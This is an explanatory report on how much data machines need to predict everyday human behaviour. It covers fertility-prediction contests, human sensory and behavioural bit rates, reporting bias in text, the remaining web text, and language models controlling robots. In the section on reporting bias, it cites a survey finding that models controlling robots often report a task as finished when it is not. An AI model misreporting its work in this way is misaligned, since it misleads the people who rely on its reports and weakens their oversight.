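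The Dutch contest PreFer offers a cleaner test because its organisers varied the amount of data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. One version used a survey with over 30,000 variables, but only 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing. The other used population registers with about 4 million people for training. The organisers scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that were predicted. A perfect score is 1.

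| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic regression | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated plans for children | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling from the biology of reproduction | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Births were more common among the survey's respondents (22%) than in the whole population (15%), which raises the survey models' F1 scores. With the rates matched, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no lower than the best register model's. Sivak and colleagues also linked the two sources and tested both models on the same 395 people, and the register model had the larger error.

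The registers did contain useful information, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. When the organisers cut the register training set to the size of the survey, the best model scored 0.50 instead of 0.59. Most of the gain from a larger training set came by about 100,000 people, and the millions after that added very little. Two newer kinds of model, a version of life2vec and an adapted language model, both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method built from decision trees. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) concludes that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy.

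To find out how much of the error was chance, the team simulated people for whom having a child depended only on their age, partnership and plans, and on luck in conception, pregnancy loss and contraception. The ceiling on accuracy is lower if contraceptive failure causes all unplanned births, about 17% of the Dutch total, and higher if it causes only 1% of births. Even the lower estimate is well above what the best models achieved. But the simulation assumes that nobody changes their mind, separates or puts off trying for a child, so the true ceiling is probably lower.

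A model needs a smaller sample if it has already learned about typical lives elsewhere. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to the histories of about 65,000 participants in a German household study. Given part of a person's history, the model predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for decision trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for decision trees. Pretraining on text apparently reduced learning error, especially about timing. But the task is easier than the Dutch one, because the model is told that some event comes next, and certain events follow others almost automatically, as leaving military service follows joining it.

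### When people disagree with themselves

People do not always give the same answer twice, which limits how well anyone else can predict their answers. Retest reliability is how consistently people answer the same question when asked again after a short time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults a set of standard survey questions twice, two weeks apart, for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. When their answers differed, they had presumably changed their minds, been undecided or misread the question.

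A model can't be expected to do much better than that, though 79.5% is not a strict ceiling. If a woman answers yes with a probability of 0.88 each time, regardless of what she said before, her two answers will match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 88% of the time. If instead 59% of people's answers never change and the other 41% are coin tosses, the retest agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 79.5%. More generally, if people answer from fixed probabilities and each answer is independent of the last, a retest agreement of *r* puts the best possible accuracy between *r* and √*r*, which here is between 79.5% and 89%.

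Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so a model can gain only about 20 to 30 percentage points by telling people apart. The best model in the study reached 75.2%, close to the point where most of its remaining errors could come from the participants' own inconsistency.

Averages over several answers are steadier than single answers. Personality scores, which combine several questions, had a correlation of 0.95 across the two weeks, compared with 0.76 for survey questions with ranked answers. Nobody has comparable figures for most everyday actions, because researchers can't return a cook to the same moment at the stove to see whether she would reach for the handle again.

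### Lives, next actions and habits

It is far easier to predict what people usually do than what one person will do. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 15% chance of having a child, the total will be within about 70 of 1,500 in 19 cases out of 20, even if nobody can predict who the parents will be. Lundberg and colleagues likewise point out that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary widely. The forecast still fails if the 15% chance changes, so a model of habits needs recent data.

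Most computer work depends on habits of this kind, such as how clients word a request or what layout an accountant expects. The individual matters when a request is ambiguous, and the system can usually ask them what they meant.

Physical work around people requires predicting one person's next action, often only seconds ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect short horizons to be an exception to the general unpredictability of lives, since less can happen in that time. But the location studies suggest that overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. A household robot that always predicted that a person would carry on as she was would be right nearly all the time, but would fail whenever she turned round with a full pan. Its designers need to test it on the moments when people change what they are doing, which make up a small part of any recording.

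To deal with people, a system needs to predict their habits and their next reaction, but it seldom needs to predict how their lives will turn out. A home carer can work well without knowing whether a client's grandson will finish school. A bank or court that relies on such forecasts has to accept frequent errors. Where a longer forecast is useful, the Dutch results suggest that asking people about their plans is better than collecting more records about them, since only 38% of the survey models in the contest did better than the regression on stated plans alone.

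## How much experience does a person learn from?

People predict everyday life well enough to cook, hold jobs and get on with one another. The amount of experience they learn this from in a single lifetime is an obvious benchmark for how much data a machine needs. Published estimates of that amount differ by a factor of more than a million, depending on whether they count the information that reaches the brain or what a person does with it.

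### What a four-year-old has seen

The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who founded AMI, a company that builds world models. He uses it to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, in the first four years. The two million nerve fibres from the eyes to the brain, carrying 10 bytes a second each, would deliver 20 megabytes a second, or a little over 10¹⁵ bytes in that time. A large language model of the time had trained on 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. On these figures, the child takes in 50 times as much data as the model over the four years, and passes the model's total after about 300 hours awake.

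By the summer of 2026 he was making a more modest comparison. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount by eye. That matches a rate of 2 megabytes a second:

5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

The child's fifty-fold lead disappeared because the figure for text had grown fivefold and the figure for the eyes had fallen tenfold.

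The lower rate has better support. A post on the forum LessWrong about the data needs of brains and machines checks the 2024 figure against work by Koch and colleagues (2006), who measured the signals of guinea-pig retinal cells. They estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or roughly 10 bits per fibre, whereas LeCun had assumed 10 bytes. Because the two eyes see much of the same scene, the post counts them as 1.2 eyes, which gives 1.5 megabytes a second for both. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives about 2 megabytes a second, based on a different figure for each eye.

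The post then extends the calculation to age 12 and gets about 300 terabytes. It compares this with 40 trillion tokens, the size of the largest training set it lists for a model with downloadable weights. Those tokens take up about 80 terabytes of storage, or 20 terabytes if each carries only 4 bits of information. The child's total is therefore about 4 or 15 times as large, depending on how the text is measured.

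In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the host objected that language is compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than anything language can express, and people plan physical tasks with mental models that have little to do with words. Both points can be true, since a child may learn more from watching a cup tip over for a few seconds than from looking at an empty kitchen for hours.

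### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people's actions convey about 10 bits of information a second. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 2 words a second. English words average about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit because readers can largely guess what comes next. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random characters.

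People seem to face a similar limit in tasks that don't depend on finger speed. In one memory sport, contestants study a shuffled pack of cards and must recall the order five minutes after first seeing it. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits, which gives a rate of about 18 bits a second. Other tasks that Zheng and Meister list range from 5 bits a second for memorising zeros and ones to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is a rough figure for a fairly wide range.

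At 10 bits a second, 16,000 waking hours come to 5.8 × 10⁸ bits, or 72 megabytes, which is about the size of two minutes of compressed video.

| What the estimate counts | Bits a second | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sensitive cone cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes |
| One optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 720 terabytes |
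| Both optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves, at 2 megabytes a second | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
| Both optic nerves (LessWrong post) | 12 million | 86 terabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

The 115 terabytes is 1.6 million times the 72 megabytes because the two figures measure opposite ends of the same process. The larger figure is based on how much data the optic nerves can carry to the brain. When a cook looks at a pan, that data includes the pattern of the tiles, the flicker of the flame and the same pan again a moment later. The smaller figure is based on how quickly the cook can pick out facts and act on them, such as that the oil is smoking or that the handle points left.

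A training set is raw input, so its size should be compared with the larger number. The smaller number is closer to what a learner gets out of the data. A company can't save money by recording only the 72 megabytes, because someone would first have to know which few bits in each second mattered, and working that out is a large part of what the learner has to learn.

The behavioural rate also leaves out information that matters for physical work. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that Zheng and Meister had omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover when they trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. The typing example also treats the force of each keystroke as noise, which is reasonable for a typist, but a robot picking up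 an egg needs to use the right force.

### How much a person can keep

People can't retain more than they take in, so their intake sets a rough upper limit on what they learn. Zheng and Meister imagine someone who absorbs 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping or forgetting anything. That person would accumulate about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, just under 4 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each can store about 5 bits, their combined capacity is about 50 terabytes, so the brain could store what it learns very inefficiently without running out of space.

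The 4-gigabyte figure would be too low if people also learned a lot without noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Edges in a normal environment span 180 degrees of orientation, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Even a kitten that adapted perfectly would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

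This argument works well for the general statistics of what animals see, which are much the same everywhere in the visual field. It is weaker for the knowledge a household robot needs, such as how a wet plate slips, how a full bag sags and how hard a drawer sticks. These are separate facts, and people pick up many of them without being able to put them into words. The 4-gigabyte figure is best read as a limit on what people can knowingly take in and recall.

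### The words a child hears

Speech allows a more direct comparison, since children and language models both learn from words. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit of a million words a month on the speech around a child, or 60 million words by age five and about 200 million by age 20. The LessWrong post cites recordings of younger children which suggest that they hear only a few million words a year from adults, or tens of millions by age 12.

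Forty trillion tokens are about 30 trillion words. At a million words a month, a person would need 2.5 million years to hear them all. A model trained on that many tokens has had about 300,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old who has heard 100 million words.

BabyLM is a research contest to see what a language model can learn from at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child hears by age 13. According to the post, entrants gained little from arranging the training text as a curriculum, and children pick up most of what they learn without anything like one. The contest result gives little support to one popular explanation, that children learn efficiently because adults present language in a helpful order, starting with simple sentences.

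Brain size is another possible explanation for the gap. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest current models, if one synapse counts as one parameter. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model of unlimited size would match Chinchilla's loss on about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is about a seventh of the data, but still about 1,400 times the number of tokens in 100 million words. If the formula holds even roughly for models that large, size explains only a small part of the gap.

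A child also hears words while looking at, touching and wanting the things they refer to. By the time someone points at a zebra and names it, the child already knows about animals, legs and stripes, and only has to attach the word to something familiar. A model trained on text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". The count of 100 million words therefore leaves out everything the child learned before hearing the word.

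### Machines with a child's view

Researchers can test this directly by training a model on what a child saw and heard. Their main source is SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes an experiment that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published in 2024. They used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child, Sam, wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and paired still frames with transcripts of the speech heard at the time. One network converted the pictures into numbers and another converted the words, and training brought the two into a common format so that the model could match them. Given four pictures and a word such as "ball", the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared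 with 25% for guessing. It also recognised many objects in pictures that did not come from Sam's recordings.

Sixty-one hours is about 1% of the time Sam was awake in those 19 months, so the model learned a surprising amount from very little. But it learned only tens of words, all names of physical objects. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", a pattern unlike children's. Vong's team presented the result as evidence of what a machine, and possibly a person, can learn from such input. They did not claim that children learn this way.

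Naming what is in a picture is also easier than predicting what will happen next. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on all of SAYCam to see whether it would learn basic physics. V-JEPA, a design from LeCun's former group at Meta, hides parts of a video and predicts a summary of what is missing instead of every pixel. The researchers tested this model and three others on IntPhys 2, which requires a model to tell possible events from impossible ones.

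| Learner | Hours of video | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, children's cameras | 472 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE (a different design), children's cameras | 472 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA, online tutorials | 128 | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2, mixed video collections | 1.73 million | 0.52 |
| People | | 0.96 |

Guessing scores 0.50, so none of the models did much better than a coin toss.

The study has two published abstracts. One says that training on the children's video "does not lead to significant performance improvements". The other, under the firmer title *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, says that the model "performs comparably" despite having 0.01% of the data. Both descriptions fit the scores, but someone who read only the second could conclude that the child's view is ten thousand times more efficient. The large model had learned hardly anything that the test could detect.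 The 0.01% figure is also slightly low, since 472 hours is nearer 0.03% of 1.73 million.

The evidence better supports the cautious title. SAYCam covers only about 3% of one child's waking hours up to the age of four, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that more recordings of the same kind might give better results. SAYCam also doesn't record touch or movement, which they suspect may be essential.

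V-JEPA 2's score is the bigger problem for an argument based on volume. Its training video was more than 100 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Infants show before their first birthday, after perhaps 4,000 waking hours, that they expect hidden objects to go on existing. A shortage of footage therefore doesn't explain the model's score. LeCun said in 2026 that AMI's video models already detect impossible events. If they do so reliably, that would suggest that V-JEPA 2 lacked the right training method.

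### What children start with

Infants may need less data because evolution has already partly shaped their brains. The genome limits how much information they can inherit this way. It has about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemicals, so each base carries 2 bits. That makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, even on Zheng and Meister's generous assumption that every base shapes the brain independently.

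This is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so much of the detailed wiring has to come from general rules or from experience. But it is about ten times the 72 megabytes that a four-year-old has taken in at the behavioural rate. Both figures are upper limits, and the true inheritance is surely smaller, but by this estimate a child could get as much information from ancestors as from experience.

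A small number of genetic instructions can specify many connections if the brain reuses them. The human retina contains many millions of nerve cells but only about 100 types, spread evenly across the field of view, so changing one gene can alter the same connection in thousands of places. Engineers borrowed this idea for image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same edge or corner detector everywhere in the picture, so it doesn't have to learn the detector again for each position.

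Evolution also supplies drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which direct a child's attention towards things worth learning. The LessWrong post points out that these drives are the outcome of hundreds of millions of years of selection, in which each animal's life was one trial. A developer who takes a child's 16,000 hours as the target has to substitute for what the child inherited, either by design or with more data.

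### Children who cannot see

In reply to the LessWrong post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that if the quantity of visual data explained human intelligence, children blind from birth should be at a severe disadvantage. He observed that blind and deafblind people are basically as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He estimated from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the data going to the brain. By that estimate, a blind four-year-old would have received less than 10¹² bytes instead of 10¹⁴.

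LeCun's answer, given at a summit in Paris and reported by Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is "For blind children, it's touch." Nobody in the exchange has firm figures to show whether touch could make up for the volume of data lost without vision. Byrnes's estimate leaves less than 1% of the total for all the other senses together. The post's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might add as much again as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive half the usual total.

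If Byrnes's figure is right, a person can manage with a hundredth of the usual sensory data, and LeCun's comparison is much less convincing. The objection is much weaker if the other figure is right. In either case, blind children learn about objects by handling them and about people largely by listening and talking, so video is not the only way to come to understand everyday life.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

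LeCun often contrasts self-driving cars with a 17-year-old, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system.

The LessWrong post calls the comparison unfair because people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". By LeCun's count of waking hours, a 17-year-old has been awake for at least 68,000 hours, and driving lessons make up about 0.03% of that. Learners can already judge distances, recognise a pedestrian and guess that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road.

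An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which the post describes, shows how much such background knowledge helps people. The researchers disguised the cues that people rely on in a simple video game, for instance by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main cues together, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and explored nearly at random. A learning program that started without human knowledge was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the same kinds of cue from a smaller game, because it had never used them.

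The car's computer is also a handicap, because it limits the size of the model. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. The author argues that a small model needs far more driving data to compensate for its size, and that past some point more miles wouldn't help.

Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's entire data set is unfair, but he thought machines would still do worse than people in a fair comparison. He argued that no existing general learning program could drive as well as a person after training on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

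The author conceded that some algorithms are still missing but doubted that the method would be easier, partly because the resulting model would not fit in a car. As a test case, the author proposed a much larger version of an existing game-playing program, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's hardware and about two years of varied driving experience. The author gave it a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but only slightly more than the time a four-year-old has been awake.

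## How much about everyday life can be learned from text?

Text is the easiest large record of everyday life to collect, and a model can now train on about 300,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. But people write for readers who already know how pans, doors and neighbours behave, so they leave most of that out. How much a model can learn about everyday life from text therefore depends on what people write down as well as how much they write.

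### Typing it in

The first large attempts to give computers common sense used knowledge that people had written down, not machine learning. Cyc, a decades-long project to write such knowledge as logical statements, reached about 25 million statements about 1.5 million concepts. ConceptNet took a looser approach, storing knowledge as simple links between words and phrases, such as "knife, used for, cutting". Its first volunteers completed sentences such as "a knife is used for ...", and the project later merged their answers with dictionaries and other databases. Speer, Chin and Havasi reported about 21 million links between 8 million words and phrases in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2017).

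Cyc averages about 17 statements per concept, and a cook knows far more than 17 things about a frying pan. Much of that knowledge depends on circumstances. For example, a steel handle burns a cook's hand after the pan has been on the flame for a few minutes, unless there is a cloth around it. A ConceptNet link can't express such conditions. Cyc's logic can, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. Neither includes the probabilities that a predictive model needs, such as how often a hurried cook grabs the handle with a bare hand.

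### From a million words to 30 billion

A model can learn facts from text without anyone listing them, but it may need a great deal of text. To measure how much, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 language models with RoBERTa, a leading model of the time that had trained on about 30 billion words. The 12 models had trained from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books.

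To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, only one of which is acceptable English. A model passed if it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. To test word meaning and sentence structure, they froze each model and trained a small program to read features, such as who did what to whom, from the model's internal numbers. To test common sense, they used the Winograd task, in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the pan didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too big", "it" is the pan. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the cupboard. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know that a pan must be smaller than a cupboard to fit inside it.

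Models needed relatively little text to learn grammar. Those trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of people on the sentence pairs, and 300 times as much text added only another 6 points. In the tests of internal features, the researchers estimated that models made 90% of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words. The Winograd score, by contrast, rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The researchers also trained the models further on five tests of reading and reasoning. Most of those scores improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and all but perhaps one were still rising at 30 billion.

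A 13-year-old who has heard about 100 million words understands pans and cupboards, but has also seen and handled them. The evidence on common sense is weaker than the evidence on grammar because it rests mainly on one noisy task. Unlike the smaller models, RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages, so some of its advantage may come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

Zhang and colleagues expected further gains from 10 to 100 times more text, and later models did improve. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder version of the pronoun task on which people score about 94%. On HellaSwag, which asks which of four continuations best fits an everyday scene, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, almost the same as people. Both tests had been public since 2019, so the model may have seen some of the questions during training. Both are also multiple-choice,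 and picking the sensible answer from a few options is much easier than giving the right probability to each thing a cook might do next.

### What people don't write down

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme found that the word "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed" in a very large collection of web text. A program that used these counts to judge how often things happen would estimate that murder is more common than breathing. They used the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between how often people write about events and how often the events happen.

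A small calculation shows why more text does not cure it. Suppose cooks pick up a hot pan safely 10,000 times for every 10 times they burn themselves. One burn in ten ends up in a message or a forum post, but only one safe grip in 10,000 does. The text then contains one account of a burn and one account of a safe grip. In general, the share of accounts that describe event *i* is

share in text = *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *f*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

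where *f* is how often an event happens and *r* is the chance that somebody writes about it. A model that learned only from such accounts would put the risk of a burn at 50%, when the true figure is about 0.1%. With a thousand times as much text it would still say 50%, only more confidently. This is neither learning error nor irreducible error.

Models can combine information from safety manuals, accident statistics and novels in which someone lifts a pan in passing, rather than only counting how often an event is described. Shwartz and Choi tested how far this helps in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). The models they tested were better than simple counting at judging common but unmentioned events, but they overestimated very rare events even more than the text overrepresents them.

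Rare facts are a different problem, because the text about them is accurate but scarce. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), counted how many training documents mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. The language model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were a thousand times as many. Newer models know more, but in early 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 still answered only 62.5% of the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA correctly. The test's makers had picked questions that earlier models tended to get wrong, so the score exaggerates how often the model would be wrong in ordinary use. Many household facts are rarer still, and some, such as which drawer sticks in a particular kitchen, are not written down anywhere.

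Models from 2026 rarely fail written questions about what is obvious. They do worse when they have to look at a scene and judge it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of general models that control robots, cites a test in which a model had to recognise when a question about a scene could not be answered from what it had observed. The best model spotted 43% of these questions, compared with 91% for people. The survey also reports that models controlling a robot often report a task as finished when it isn't. This may be partly because instructions for fetching a cup usually don't include checking that the cup is in your hand. These models also learn from images, so their failures can't be blamed on text alone.

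Reporting bias matters least in computer work, where the text is often the work itself, including code, error messages, spreadsheets and emails. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's November 2026 model, reports a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating ordinary desktop software. The same model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, so even in computer work, text and the training that follows it have not covered everything a client expects.

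Text is a good record of what people say to each other in writing, since letters, forum threads and chat logs contain actual requests, refusals and apologies. It is a poor record of what people do, because they describe quarrels and weddings much more often than waiting for the kettle to boil.

### How much text is left

If common sense keeps improving with more text, the supply matters. The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI that the team later revised. It starts with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

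250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each of these figures is uncertain, and the number of pages could be almost five times higher. The team ran the calculation many times with values drawn from the likely ranges and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The team then made two adjustments. Much web text is spam, duplicates or fragments, and experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. Training on the same text several times also helps up to a point, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by 3 to 5. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is 20% and 3.9, so the effective stock is

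510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's own summary of the work gives 300 trillion tokens. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the page count. Without the allowance for repetition, only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text remain.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold, to 400 trillion tokens, in log 40 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years. This gives the study's median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, within a range from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would use up the stock slightly sooner.

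The trend implies a largest training set of 60 trillion to 90 trillion tokens by late 2026. The largest known set for a model with downloadable weights is 40 trillion tokens, and the leading American companies keep their figures secret. Forty trillion is a tenth of the effective stock, but if all of it were distinct text by human writers, it would amount to two fifths of the good text on the indexed web. The forecast has therefore neither failed nor clearly come true. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, also counted images, video and audio, and estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030.

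Search engines reach only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, holds about 3,100 trillion. Private messages probably describe ordinary days better than public pages do, but whether a company may use them is both a legal and a technical question.

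Training on the remaining public text would probably improve a model's average predictions only slightly. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 40 trillion to 400 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.013 nats, or less than 1%. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and a small average improvement could still include a large gain on rare events. The gain would be small for events that people never write down.

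### Language models at the controls of a robot

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks researchers found that it could control robot arms without training it themselves on recordings of robots at work. Until 2026 there was a good case that text-heavy training could not take a machine far in the physical world. Robot makers trained separate models, called policies, on such recordings to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Williams (2026) describes an early demonstration of Astra in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. An OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth iteration the painting was remarkably good.

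*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The model receives camera images and the arm's current position, then outputs a command that gives a distance in metres, a rotation and how far to open the gripper. An ordinary controller carries out the command, and the model receives new images and a report of how far the arm ended up from its target. The cycle repeats until the task is done or the model reaches the step limit.

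Astra scored well on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks that test whether a robot can recognise objects, understand how they relate and follow a procedure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an NVIDIA study, *Astranomy*, in which Astra completed 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked in a longer session as an agent. The best specialised policy on the test's leaderboard scored 51.0%. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 85.6%. A separate team reported lower figures for Astra in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), with 57.1% under the standard allowance of steps and 69.2% with ten times as many.

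RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, is harder. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reported a 22.5% success rate for Astra, higher than any of the 40 public policies. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.3%. It beat Astra in three of the five groups of tasks, but Astra had the higher overall score because it scored about 30% in the other two, where DM0.5 scored 11% and 2%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic ran these tests itself, at each model's highest effort setting.

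Scores on real hardware are lower but rising quickly. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts on real robots without any demonstrations. It reliably picked things up and put them down, but failed some tasks with tight constraints every time. On the team's simulated test of exact alignment and combined turning and sliding, it succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts. The robotics company XDOF runs 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on these tasks, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which various models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

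Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index, on which language models now rank first and second. On precision tasks, the index showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. A forecast based on what these models cannot do today could be out of date by spring.

Language models are still very uneven at household tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several models control of a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack,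 and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

### Are the comparisons fair?

A model's score on the same test depends heavily on what else researchers give it. All figures below are for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. The rows without a name come from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*.

| What the model had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written recipes for the tasks, direct control of the arms | 22.5% |
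| A few general tools (Zhou and colleagues) | 26.9% |
| Highest effort setting (Anthropic) | 29.8% |
| Recipes, experience from practice scenes and more reasoning | 37.8% |
| Tools developed on the test's own tasks | 46.9% |
| A small set of general tools, nothing specific to the tasks | 69.9% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |
| General tools and about a page of guidance for each task | 85.0% |

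The specialised policies usually had none of this help. According to the survey, the language model received a recipe in several comparisons and the policies did not. Extra steps also matter. One system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers recounted it under RoboDojo's normal step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes came after that limit. Some systems can also check with the simulator whether they have succeeded, which they could not do in a real kitchen. When researchers removed this signal, two systems' average scores fell from 83 to 64 and from 42 to 26.

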